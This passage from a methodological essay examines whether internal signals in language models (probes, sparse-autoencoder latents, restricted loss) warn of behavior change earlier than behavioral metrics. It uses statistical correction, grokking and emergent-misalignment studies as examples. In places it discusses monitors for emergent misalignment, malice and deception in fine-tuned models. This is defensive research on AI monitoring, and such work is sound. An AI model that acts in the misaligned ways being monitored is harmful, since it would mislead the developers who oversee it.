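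The stricter threshold delays the internal onset. In the simulated run, where the true lead is zero, assume the internal score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. One probe read at 10 checkpoints needs a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations to keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Ignoring noise, the score reaches this threshold at step 752. With 100 probes, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 3.89 standard deviations and the onset moves to step 798. With 2.1 million latents, the threshold is 5.86 standard deviations and the onset is at step 845. A single, equally precise behavioral metric would still have its onset at step 752. If the probes truly led by 40 steps, the 100-probe correction would make them appear to lag by 6 steps.

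Part of this delay is unnecessary, because Bonferroni's threshold is as strict for probes that duplicate each other as for independent ones. In a transformer, each layer adds an update to a running total, so neighboring layers have similar activations. Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, and the experimenter usually runs the same prompts at each. Bennett, Baird and colleagues make the same point about brain scans, where a voxel's value is highly correlated with those around it. If all 100 probes were copies of one another, the set would cross falsely no more often than a single probe, and the entire 46-step delay would be unnecessary.

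Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, show that correcting for multiple comparisons can make a test miss much of a real signal. They simulated an image with a known signal in the middle. The test detected 80% of the signal without correction, 16% with a Bonferroni correction, and 54% with a correction that controls the false discovery rate.

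### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual procedure for controlling it, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and counts the first k tests as significant.

Suppose five probes have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three probes pass. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01 for every probe, so only the first would pass.

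*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controlled the same error rate with a method that allows for correlated latents. It kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in one layer of a small language model and made a synthetic copy of each, called a knockoff. Each knockoff had the same correlations with the other latents as the original did, but no connection to the label, which was the sentiment of a movie review. A latent passed if it predicted sentiment clearly better than its knockoff. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed, so about 13 of them may be false. Keeping only the most active latents would be a poor choice for early warning, since it would discard a latent that stays inactive until trouble begins.

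A small share of false discoveries is acceptable in a list of relevant latents, but it is a bigger problem when the goal is to find the earliest one. A true response can be detected only after the change, but a false crossing can occur at any checkpoint, so false discoveries are likely to be overrepresented among the earliest onsets.

In *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) measured this effect in simulated brain recordings where two conditions began to differ at 160 milliseconds. He took the first significant time point as the onset. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, this estimate was too early in 32% of simulations, although its median was 22 milliseconds late. With a stricter correction, the maximum statistic, it was too early in only 1.5% of simulations, but its median was 44 milliseconds late. Correcting only the internal signal would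 therefore delay its detection relative to that of the behavioral signal.

### The maximum statistic on control runs

The maximum statistic controls the chance of any false crossing without assuming that the probes are independent. In a lead-time study it would work like this:

1. Express every probe's readings as standard deviations above its usual level at the same checkpoint in control runs.
2. In each control run, record the single highest reading that any probe reaches at any checkpoint.
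3. Set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed.
4. Apply that threshold to every probe in the runs where the transition occurs.

If the 100 probes are copies of one another, their highest reading is the same as any single reading, so the threshold is the same as for one probe. The threshold rises to about the Bonferroni level if the probes are independent. The experimenter doesn't have to estimate the correlations between probes, because the control runs already reflect them.

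The number of control runs needed doesn't depend on the number of probes. With 19 controls, the experimenter can take each run's maximum across all probes and use the highest of these as the threshold. A new control run's maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This 5% is an average over possible sets of controls. To be 95% confident that one particular threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the experimenter still needs 59 controls.

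### Choosing on some runs and testing on others

An experimenter can remove the head start that comes from picking the earliest probe by choosing the probe on one set of runs and measuring its lead on another. Suppose none of the 100 probes has a real lead, and the experimenter averages each probe's onsets over 10 runs and picks the earliest. Averaging reduces the timing noise from 40 steps to about 13, but the chosen probe still appears to lead by about 32 steps. In 10 new runs, its average lead will be zero, give or take 13 steps. A probe that really leads by 30 steps will still lead by about 30 in the new runs, with the same margin of error.

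This approach also avoids most of the delay from strict corrections. Only one probe enters the test, so its threshold needs no correction for the other 99. In the simulated run, the internal onset moves back from step 798 to step 752. However, fewer runs remain for the test.

Probes must be chosen on one set of training runs and their lead times estimated on another. Much of the timing noise in a lead-time study may come from the run itself, for example from the order of its training data. If so, a probe that was early by luck in one run would also be early on new prompts from that run. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, split their data by prompt instead, choosing their latents on 7,063 prompts and making all their estimates on another 1,755. That design is sound for their question, which is how latents affect a model's output.

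When there are too few runs to split, shrinkage is an alternative, and Lazic prefers it to adjusting p-values. It pulls each estimate toward the average of all the estimates, and pulls harder when more of their spread is noise:

adjusted lead = average lead + [true variance / (true variance + noise variance)] × (measured lead − average lead)

In the example of 100 probes that change together, all the spread is noise and the true variance is zero, so the winner's lead of 100 steps shrinks to the average lead, which is also zero. But the experimenter needs a good estimate of the noise, which usually takes several runs.

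### Two published searches

Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million latents, one of the largest sets of internal candidates in this literature. They ranked the latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then added each of these to GPT-4o's activations and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The toxic-persona latent was tenth in the original ranking and had the strongest effect on behavior.

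Neither step favored latents for changing early, so the earliest-of-many effect does not obviously explain why this latent responded at 5% bad data. The ranking did use models that were already misaligned, which is a separate problem. The behavioral search was much smaller. The main comparison used one misalignment score, although the rate of insecure code rose earlier.

Nghiem and colleagues fixed their seven trait directions using the original model, before any fine-tuning, and did not search for directions. To check that the choice of directions mattered, they built the same kind of monitor on seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, and on seven random directions, averaging the results over 10 random draws.

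| Directions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Unrelated concepts | 36.9% |
| Random | 43.9% |

All three monitors had seven inputs and used the same regression method, so the difference must come from the directions. With only ten random draws, the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can't give a p-value below 0.09, but the gap is very large. The team also reports every regression method it tried on the trait directions, with miss rates from 1.8% to 16.6%. These results are about detection rather than lead time, as the monitor's alarms mostly coincided with the change in behavior.

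Reporting every candidate is good practice for lead times too. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that brain images highlight the significant regions but also show the weaker results around them. In one of its examples, the standard image shows activity on only the right side of the brain, while the fuller image also shows a weaker response on the left. A lead-time study could plot the onsets of all its probes, so that readers can see whether the earliest onset belongs to a group of early onsets or is in the tail of a distribution centered on the behavioral onset.

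### Giving behavior an equal search

A study that searches 100 internal signals should also search 100 behavioral metrics and list both sets before looking at the results. The behavioral metrics can include the harmful-answer rate on different groups of prompts, the probabilities of particular harmful answers, refusal rates, and scores for separate behaviors such as deception or sabotage. If timing noise makes the earliest of 100 probes appear 100 steps early, it does the same for the earliest of 100 behavioral metrics with the same independent noise, and the two effects cancel. With only 10 behavioral metrics, a spurious lead of about 39 steps remains.

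Testing equal numbers of probes and behavioral metrics does not fully remove the bias, because behavioral metrics computed from the same sampled answers have correlated errors. If that correlation is 0.75 and the probes' errors are independent, choosing the best of 100 candidates on each side still gives the probes a spurious lead of 50 steps. The experimenter should therefore also choose the winner on each side with one set of runs and compare the two winners on another. To control false crossings, each side needs its own maximum-statistic threshold, set from the control runs.

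The lists have to come first because the candidates can't be counted reliably afterwards. Lazic points out that researchers can choose which tests to group together for a correction. Once they have looked at the data, the number of tests should also include every test they would have run if the patterns had been different. In a lead-time study, probes that the experimenter plotted and abandoned therefore count as candidates.

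Researchers who develop internal signals may object that the search is part of what makes their method valuable. A network contains millions of quantities to examine, some of which may really change early, and limiting the search to as many quantities as there are behavioral metrics would lose that advantage. Wang and colleagues' results support this. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic-persona latent and three latents for sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. A random latent would have a 1 in 21,000 chance of ranking that high. The team also says sparse autoencoders led to progress faster than simpler methods.

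This is a good argument for allowing large searches over internal signals, but the evidence needed depends on the claim. A developer who wants an alarm can search as many latents as compute allows, provided that the chosen one keeps its lead in new runs. A researcher who wants to claim that models change internally before their behavior changes has to search internal and behavioral signals equally hard. Otherwise, a behavioral metric that nobody looked for may change just as early.

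## Behavioral metrics chosen with hindsight

An experimenter who has already seen the curves can get almost any lead time by choosing the right behavioral metric. Someone promoting a new probe is more likely to err by keeping a coarse metric, such as a pass/fail score, because it responds late and makes the internal signal look early. A skeptic is more likely to err by searching through many behavioral metrics and picking the one that happened to move first, which makes the internal signal look late.

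Even when a run has no true lead, noise alone can create an apparent lead or lag, depending on which behavioral metric the experimenter reports. With the same timing errors as in the probe example, the earliest of ten metrics comes about 62 steps too soon and the latest about 62 steps too late, so the measured lead can be about −62 or +62 steps. Real differences between metrics can be much larger.

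### How a pass/fail score hides gradual change

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the one it assigns the higher probability. If the correct answer's probability follows the curve z of the simulated run, it rises from 0.01 at step 540 to 0.45 at step 980. Accuracy on this question stays at 0 throughout that rise because the wrong answer is still more likely, then jumps to 1 at step 1,000. An internal score on the same curve completes 10% of its rise by step 780, so it appears to lead accuracy by 220 steps, even though the output probabilities were changing at the same time as the score.

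Long answers have a similar effect. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability p^L. The table assumes that p follows z and counts 10% as the onset for both.

| Digits in the answer | Step at which 10% of answers are fully correct | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 0 |
| 2 | 923 | 143 |
| 5 | 1,054 | 273 |
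| 10 | 1,135 | 355 |
| 20 | 1,210 | 430 |

In every row, the internal score and the accuracy per digit change together. An experimenter could lengthen the lead just by setting longer sums.

The formula comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which uses it to explain "emergent abilities" that small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. The paper compares finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one run. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the target, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead, the sudden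 jumps became steady improvement. They also made the first error deliberately, creating apparent jumps in small image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Graded metrics also need to be chosen with care. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that GPT-3's accuracy on the longer problems still rose from under 10% to nearly 100%, and that this rise looks smooth in Schaeffer and colleagues' plots partly because the axis is logarithmic.

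In another example they cite, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit was 22%, 43% and 93%. By this estimate, the middle model gets about twice as many digits right as the smallest, though it looks almost as incapable on complete answers. An experimenter who looked only at complete answers would date the change too late.

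### The tipping point that graded metrics did not remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that a graded metric doesn't remove. Its evidence is closer to a lead-time study because it comes from checkpoints saved during training. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each about every 43 billion tokens. On 8 of 12 benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The same tipping point appeared when the team repeated the analysis on MMLU and a Chinese exam with two graded metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

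The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The score can fall just because a model becomes less confident, even if it is no better at picking the right answer. A model that puts 0.7 on one of four options at random and 0.1 on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it puts 0.25 on every option instead, the score falls to 0.75. The score did fall before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues found that it was still no better there than if the model had given every option equal probability.

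More data can't fix this form of the second error. An experimenter who dated the change in behavior by the first fall in the Brier score could conclude that it came long before any internal signal, even though the model had only become less overconfident in its guesses. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that a metric, continuous or not, has to be interpreted against a baseline suited to the task. In a lead-time study, the behavioral metric should give partial credit, and its onset should be the point where the score becomes better than guessing.

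By 2026, researchers had evidence that sudden jumps in performance with model size were not purely a measurement artifact or a simple threshold effect. In their updated survey, Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, varying only the seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes grew smoothly with size, but a plot with one run per size could show a sudden jump. In a second experiment, with 80 seeds of small Qwen models, the two groups were still visible when performance was measured with a graded loss. Gu and colleagues (2025) also found sharp transitions in validation loss. However, Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models and found no sharp jump with size on any of 12 benchmarks.

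*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden changes within training runs. It used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. Capabilities appeared abruptly and at random when a model learned the attention patterns the task required.

Using a graded behavioral metric as the comparator will shorten some leads and leave others intact. If the probability of the correct answer stays flat and then jumps, a lead over it is much better evidence than a lead over accuracy. In grokking, for example, the natural comparator for a graded internal measure such as restricted loss is test loss, not test accuracy. Experimenters should date the change in each run separately, because averaging across runs can turn jumps into a ramp. If ten runs jump from 0% to 100% at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their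 average reaches 10% at step 1,000, when nine of the ten models still can't do the task.

Du and colleagues' result also provides a competing warning signal: pretraining loss, a behavioral metric that falls smoothly toward 2.2 while exam scores are still at chance. An internal signal that rises over the same period would have to give a better forecast than the loss does. However, the 2.2 threshold was also chosen with hindsight, and Du and colleagues warn that loss values from models trained on different text aren't directly comparable.

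### A dose study with tuned questions

Tests for misalignment can also be too coarse. A small exploratory experiment from 2026 compared how much bad training data it took to change a model's activations with how much it took to change its answers. The experimenter fine-tuned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The internal measure was the cosine distance between each model's activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. This distance grows with the angle between the two sets of activations.

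The distance reached 28% of its full-dose value at 5% bad data and 45% at 10%. Judge models graded the answers to about 400 open-ended questions and flagged a meaningful share only at the full dose. This lead is measured in dose rather than training steps, but the choice of behavioral metric used for comparison matters in the same way.

The experimenter then had an AI agent rewrite the questions. For each of 20 prompts, the agent looked for the lowest dose at which two judges both scored the answer at least 10 points worse than the benign model's, and it tried to lower the average of these doses. The best version lowered it from about 91% to 76%. The winning questions tended to offer fixed options, raise the stakes or give the model an excuse to relax its standards. With them, the judges detected misalignment at the 50% dose. The models were the same, but the gap between the lowest doses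 detectable with the two measurements had shrunk from 95 percentage points to 45.

The 50% figure is a product of hindsight, because the agent tuned the questions on the same doses that the final comparison used. Some of the prompts may have scored well by luck, and only testing them on new adapters could show how many. This bias favors the behavioral test, so it can't explain why the activations still seem to respond first. But the search was small, and it didn't find the best available test. On the 8B model, deception questions that Betley and colleagues had published earlier produced a substantially larger share of answers judged misaligned, though the scoring method was different.

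The internal result has a more serious weakness. The experimenter compared every model with a single benign one and didn't report the distance between two benign models trained from different seeds. Cosine distance can't be negative, so ordinary variation between runs always adds to it. If two benign models were typically 25% of the full-dose distance apart, and the effects simply added up, the bad data would account for only 3 of the 28 percentage points at the 5% dose. The increase from 28% to 45% between the two lowest doses suggests that the bad data had an effect, but confirming this would take several seeds per dose. Distance also doesn't show direction, so a harmless change of the same size would give the same result.

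The standards also differed, since any drift counted as an internal response, while a behavioral response required a meaningful share of flagged answers. A fairer comparison would involve training perhaps 20 benign models, setting both thresholds from the variation among them, and testing the tuned questions on adapters the agent had never used.

### Behavior that changes before other behavior

Some behavioral metrics may give early warning of other behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in six runs, on normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of medical and mathematical data. They tested a checkpoint every 2 steps and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice. On the medical data, hallucination came before malice, by a reported 18 to 22 checkpoints.

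That lead is too long to be the gap between the two onsets. Park and colleagues date the onset of malicious answers in medicine to steps 14 to 16, only the seventh or eighth checkpoint. Hallucination rose from step 2, so the gap is about 12 to 14 steps, or 6 to 7 checkpoints. The longer figure may compare later points on the curves, such as their peaks. Either way, hallucination clearly rose first in the medical runs.

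The precursor found in the medical runs didn't carry over to mathematics, where hallucination rose above 60 while the malice score stayed below 0.75%. A developer who used it to monitor the mathematics runs would have had a false alarm. No number of additional medical runs would have revealed the problem.

Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination comes first because the model only has to relax a habit of accuracy, while malice requires it to overcome its safety training. A simpler explanation is that bad medical advice and bad mathematics both teach the model to state falsehoods. The hallucination score would then mostly measure how well the model had learned its training data, and whether malice followed would depend on the subject of that data. That would fit the finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that models learn most of the narrow task before they misbehave more broadly.

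With precursors like this, the choice of behavioral metric can easily change the sign of a lead. Suppose a probe has its onset at step 8 of a medical run, 6 to 8 steps before malice and 6 steps after hallucination. An experimenter testing whether the probe warns of malice should use malice as the behavioral onset, because hallucination is a different behavior. But hallucination can also serve as a warning of malice, so its lead time and false-alarm rate should be reported next to the probe's. Here the probe gives the later warning, so it would be worth using only if it had fewer false alarms, for instance by not firing in mathematics.

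Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar precursor in a search agent, a model trained to look up information over several turns and rewarded for good results. In four failed runs, the number of turns per task spiked about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. Verma recommends an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number of turns, but calibrated that threshold on the same four runs and calls it a rule of thumb.

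The four runs are weak evidence even for the order of events. They all tested variants of one training method, and according to Verma's summary, one ran out of memory at about step 213 and another never learned anything. An agent might also take more turns because it has learned to search more thoroughly, so the false-alarm rate has to come from successful runs, and Verma doesn't report one. Still, counting turns takes almost no computation. A study that compared an internal signal only with reward could report a 15-step lead that a log of the agent's actions would also have provided.

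### Brain scans and the previous choice

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about predicting people's decisions. In two studies, volunteers pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Patterns near the front of the brain predicted which button they would press with 60% accuracy in one study and 57% in the other, up to 10 to 12 seconds before the volunteers reported deciding.

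Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the task without a scanner. People are poor at producing random sequences, so a classifier using only a person's previous choice predicted the next one with 61.6% accuracy. In a second task, where people chose between adding and subtracting, accuracy was 64.1%. The original scans had given 71% from one brain region and 61% from another.

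Even this simple comparator's accuracy depended on which volunteers were included. The 61.6% comes from the 12 of 20 volunteers whose left and right choices were balanced enough to meet the original study's requirement. Accuracy was 55.4%, not significantly better than chance, when the analysis included everyone except one volunteer whose choices were too lopsided to analyze.

Lages and Jaworska say that their results aren't enough to dismiss the brain scans. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, a reply from the group behind the original work, explain why. In their own data, the previous choice predicted the next with 62–64% accuracy. If the scan contained only traces of the previous choice, then

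accuracy on the next choice = a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

where a is how accurately the scan reveals the previous choice and q is how accurately that choice predicts the next. With q at 63%, an accuracy of 60% would require a to be 88%. When Soon and colleagues tried to read the previous choice from the same brain signals, they found no usable information about it.

The two sides were answering different questions. The scan seems to have contained information other than a trace of the last choice, which matters for understanding how decisions form. But someone who only wanted to predict the next button press could have done about as well without a scanner. Neither paper reports a classifier given both the scan and the previous choice, which would show whether the scan improves the prediction. A lead-time study can make this comparison by forecasting the transition from earlier behavior alone,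 then from earlier behavior plus the internal signal.

### Choosing the comparator without hindsight

The simplest fix is to specify the behavioral metric before looking at the runs. The specification should include the questions, judge, scoring rule, guessing level and threshold, since changing any of these can move the onset. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend defining the acceptable range of a monitored quantity in advance when monitoring a training run.

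A metric named in advance can still be a poor one. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) registered an internal test of a small reasoning model, with a limit of 89.5 fixed beforehand to rule out a confound. During training, the internal score reached 93.25 when the model answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. But accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, so it could have missed a rise in the probability of the correct answers. The result shows that the internal score can be high while accuracy is low. To show that the internal score rises before any change in the outputs, the study would also need a graded behavioral metric.

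An experimenter who doesn't know in advance which metric will be sensitive can choose one using separate runs. In the dose study, the agent could have tuned its questions on one set of adapters and tested them on adapters with new seeds. The test runs should also differ from the tuning runs in the same ways that the eventual use will. A monitor meant for all kinds of fine-tuning needs to be tested on another subject, because the hallucination precursor would have passed every additional test on medical runs.

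The third option is to fix a small family of metrics and report the lead over each one. For the five-digit sums, the internal score leads complete answers by 273 steps and single digits by zero, so it gives early warning of complete answers but doesn't change before the outputs do. To show that a signal does change before the outputs, it would have to lead every metric in the family that validly measures the behavior. The family should stay small, because a large one will usually contain some metric that moves early by chance, and it should exclude metrics like the raw Brier score that can improve without any learning.

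This third repair is often the only one available for published studies, because everyone has already seen the curves. It requires no new training if the checkpoints still exist. Sometimes it doesn't require new answers from the model either, because the old ones can be rescored for partial credit.

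## Internal measures defined from the finished model

Internal measures can also rely on hindsight. Suppose a researcher finds the mechanism behind a new ability in a fully trained network, builds a measure of how fully that mechanism has formed, and applies it to earlier checkpoints, where it rises long before behavior changes. The lead may be real, but nobody could have acted on it, because the measure didn't exist until the run was over.

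The warning that a measure could actually have given is

usable warning = behavioral onset − later of (internal onset, first step at which anyone could compute the measure)

If a measure requires the finished model, it can't be computed until after the behavioral onset. Its usable warning is therefore negative, however early the internal onset was.

### How random drift can look like progress

Hindsight can also create a lead from nothing. One simple internal measure takes the direction from a model's initial activations to its final ones and asks how far along it each earlier checkpoint had moved. Suppose the activations have 10,000 dimensions and only drift at random, with no connection to behavior. The final position is the sum of all the random steps, so each tenth of the run contributes about a tenth of the distance along the final direction:

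expected share of the final distance at step t = t / T

where T is the length of the run. If the run lasts 2,000 steps and behavior changes at step 1,000, the measure reaches 10% of its final value at step 200 and appears to lead by 800 steps. The curve also looks convincing, because with this many dimensions the noise around the straight line has a standard deviation of at most 0.5% of the final height.

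Measuring a second run along the same direction exposes the problem. The second run drifts in unrelated directions, so its final reading is typically only about 1% of the first run's and is as likely to be negative as positive. This check works only if a direction means the same thing in both models, which is a reasonable assumption when both runs start from the same pretrained model but not when they start from different random weights.

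### Restricted and excluded loss

In the founding study of this kind, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs. The network generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

When they took the finished network apart, they found that it treats addition as rotation around a circle. It turns a number a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It combines the waves for the two inputs into waves in a + b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum:

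score(c) ≈ weighted sum over the key frequencies of cos(w(a + b − c))

Every cosine peaks at the correct answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, this network relied on five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the key frequencies.

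Their two measures use this list. To compute the restricted loss of a checkpoint, they write its logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves. They keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, and compute the loss from what remains. For the excluded loss, they delete only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers use many frequencies, so deleting five barely raises the loss of a network that has only memorized, but raises it much more for a network that relies on the rotation.

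Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, which they call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. During memorization, the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fall while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The table covers the other two phases and includes two more measures, the overall size of the weights and the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few frequencies dominate the network's weights.

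| Measure | What one must know to compute it | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | This run's key frequencies | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | This run's key frequencies | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | That the network uses waves | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
| Size of the weights | Nothing | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
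| Test loss | Nothing | Flat | Drops suddenly |

Restricted loss starts to fall before test loss does. Both measures are graded, so this lead doesn't come from comparing a graded measure with a pass/fail one. Random drift can't explain it either, because restricted loss falls only if the remaining waves point to the right answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports the same order in a network that learned to combine permutations of five objects.

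Restricted loss is only partly an internal measure. Finding the list of frequencies required looking inside the network, but the loss itself uses only the logits, so anyone with the list and the network's output probabilities for every pair could compute it. The lead therefore shows that the general solution was already present in the outputs, hidden by the memorized answers, but not that the internals changed before the outputs did.

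Restricted loss also could not have warned anyone during this run. Nanda and colleagues read the frequencies it uses from the network at epoch 40,000, but test loss began to drop at epoch 9,400, so the usable warning was −30,600 epochs. If they had read the frequencies as soon as cleanup ended, at epoch 14,000, the warning would still have come 4,600 epochs too late.

They also write that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the transition will happen. Their runs with four more seeds show part of the difficulty. Memorization again ended by about epoch 1,400, but the networks generalized at different times. If excluded loss starts to rise at about the same epoch in every run, its onset is little help in predicting when the transition will come.

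### Measures that need less hindsight

A developer could compute the Gini coefficient during training without knowing which frequencies the finished model would use. But it rises sharply only in the cleanup phase, when test loss is already dropping, so it gives little warning.

Measuring the size of the weights requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and the size starts to fall during circuit formation. But weight decay shrinks the weights whenever training loss is close to zero, whether or not the network is about to generalize. The runs in which Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 20% of the pairs could serve as controls, because those networks didn't generalize within 40,000 epochs. If the weights shrink in those runs too, the decline is a poor warning of generalization. Howe tried forecasting grokking from the size of the weights in small image networks. The forecasts worked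 in ordinary runs, but the median lead was zero in runs where an intervention held the weights at a fixed size.

If the algorithm is already known, a researcher can also look for it in an unfinished network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) takes the phases of the waves (their horizontal offsets) from networks trained on modular addition and builds idealized networks from them. Phases from checkpoints at which the real network had not generalized at all already gave substantial accuracy, so this method does not need the final model. However, the phases were also largely intact in networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalized. In the most striking case, the idealized network reached 95.8% accuracy while the network that supplied the phases scored 0.40%. An alarm based on this structure would therefore also go off in runs that never generalize.

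Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use a measure that requires only the labels. They take the activations just before the last layer, project them onto a random subspace, and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. On modular addition, permutations and a sparse parity task, between 5% and 50% of the total drop in critical dimension, measured on test data, came before generalization began.

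Those percentages also depend on hindsight, because the total fall is known only at the end. During the run, an observer would see the number decline without knowing whether it had completed 5% or 50% of its fall. The critical dimension also doesn't always fall before test accuracy improves. In a small handwritten-digit experiment that earlier researchers had reported as grokking, it rose first. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the unusual training setup and call the grokking spurious, but a rule that used a fall as the signal would have missed the improvement.

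### A parity task where the lead almost disappears

In October 2026, restricted loss got a test that didn't depend on the finished network. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd, as opposed to one of each. If we lay out all 2,304 pairs on a 48-by-48 grid, the correct answers form a checkerboard. The rule-following part of the output at any checkpoint is therefore its projection onto that checkerboard:

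a = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (logit(i, j) − mean logit) · (−1)^(i+j) / 48

To get the restricted loss, Lin and Wang keep only the mean and this checkerboard component, then measure the loss on the test pairs. The checkerboard follows from the task, so anyone could compute the measure from the first epoch onward.

In all four runs examined, which were chosen for their clear grokking, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The networks were evaluated every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead is about two readings. By comparison, about 9,250 epochs passed between perfect training accuracy and 95% test accuracy in one example run.

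Two other measures from the grokking literature did no better. The distance of the weights from their starting point leveled off early. The share of the last hidden layer's activity that follows the checkerboard stayed near zero until around the time the network generalized. This second measure is fully internal because it uses activations, but it still gave no useful warning.

This result doesn't overturn the modular addition result. The two studies differ in task and architecture as well as in the amount of hindsight, so we can't say that hindsight produced the longer lead in the earlier study. The lead may have been longer there because a network can build a solution from several waves piece by piece, while the parity rule is a single pattern. The comparison does show that grokking can occur with almost no lead in restricted loss, even when the measure is exactly right for the task.

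### A 4,000-epoch lead that takes 4,000 epochs to measure

Lin and Wang contrast these short leads with a signal of their own. At a chosen epoch they copy the network, raise or lower the weight decay for 500 epochs, restore it, and keep training until the copy generalizes. They repeat this with ten different changes and compare when each copy generalizes with when the original run does. For copies made early in the plateau, the size of the change has no consistent relation to the shift in timing. For copies made later, the higher the temporary weight decay, the earlier the copy generalizes. This pattern is present roughly 4,000 epochs before the original run reaches 90% accuracy.

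The 50 epochs run to the first fall in test loss, but the 4,000 epochs run to 90% accuracy, which comes later. A fair comparison would measure both to the same event. Doing so probably wouldn't close most of the gap, since the selected runs went from 55% to 75% accuracy in under 1,000 epochs.

The more serious problem is that the usable warning is zero or negative, because the measurement finishes no earlier than the original run generalizes. To learn whether the responses at epoch 5,500 are in order, an experimenter has to train ten copies until they generalize, which happens around epoch 9,600 in the example run. Some of those copies have reduced weight decay and so generalize later than the original.

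An experimenter could pause the original run and train the copies ahead of it, but a single unmodified copy would then show the date of the transition directly, with a tenth of the computation. The complete scan of the example run used 3,310 copies. If each generalized at about the same epoch as the original, together they trained for about 17 million epochs, some 1,700 times as many as the run itself.

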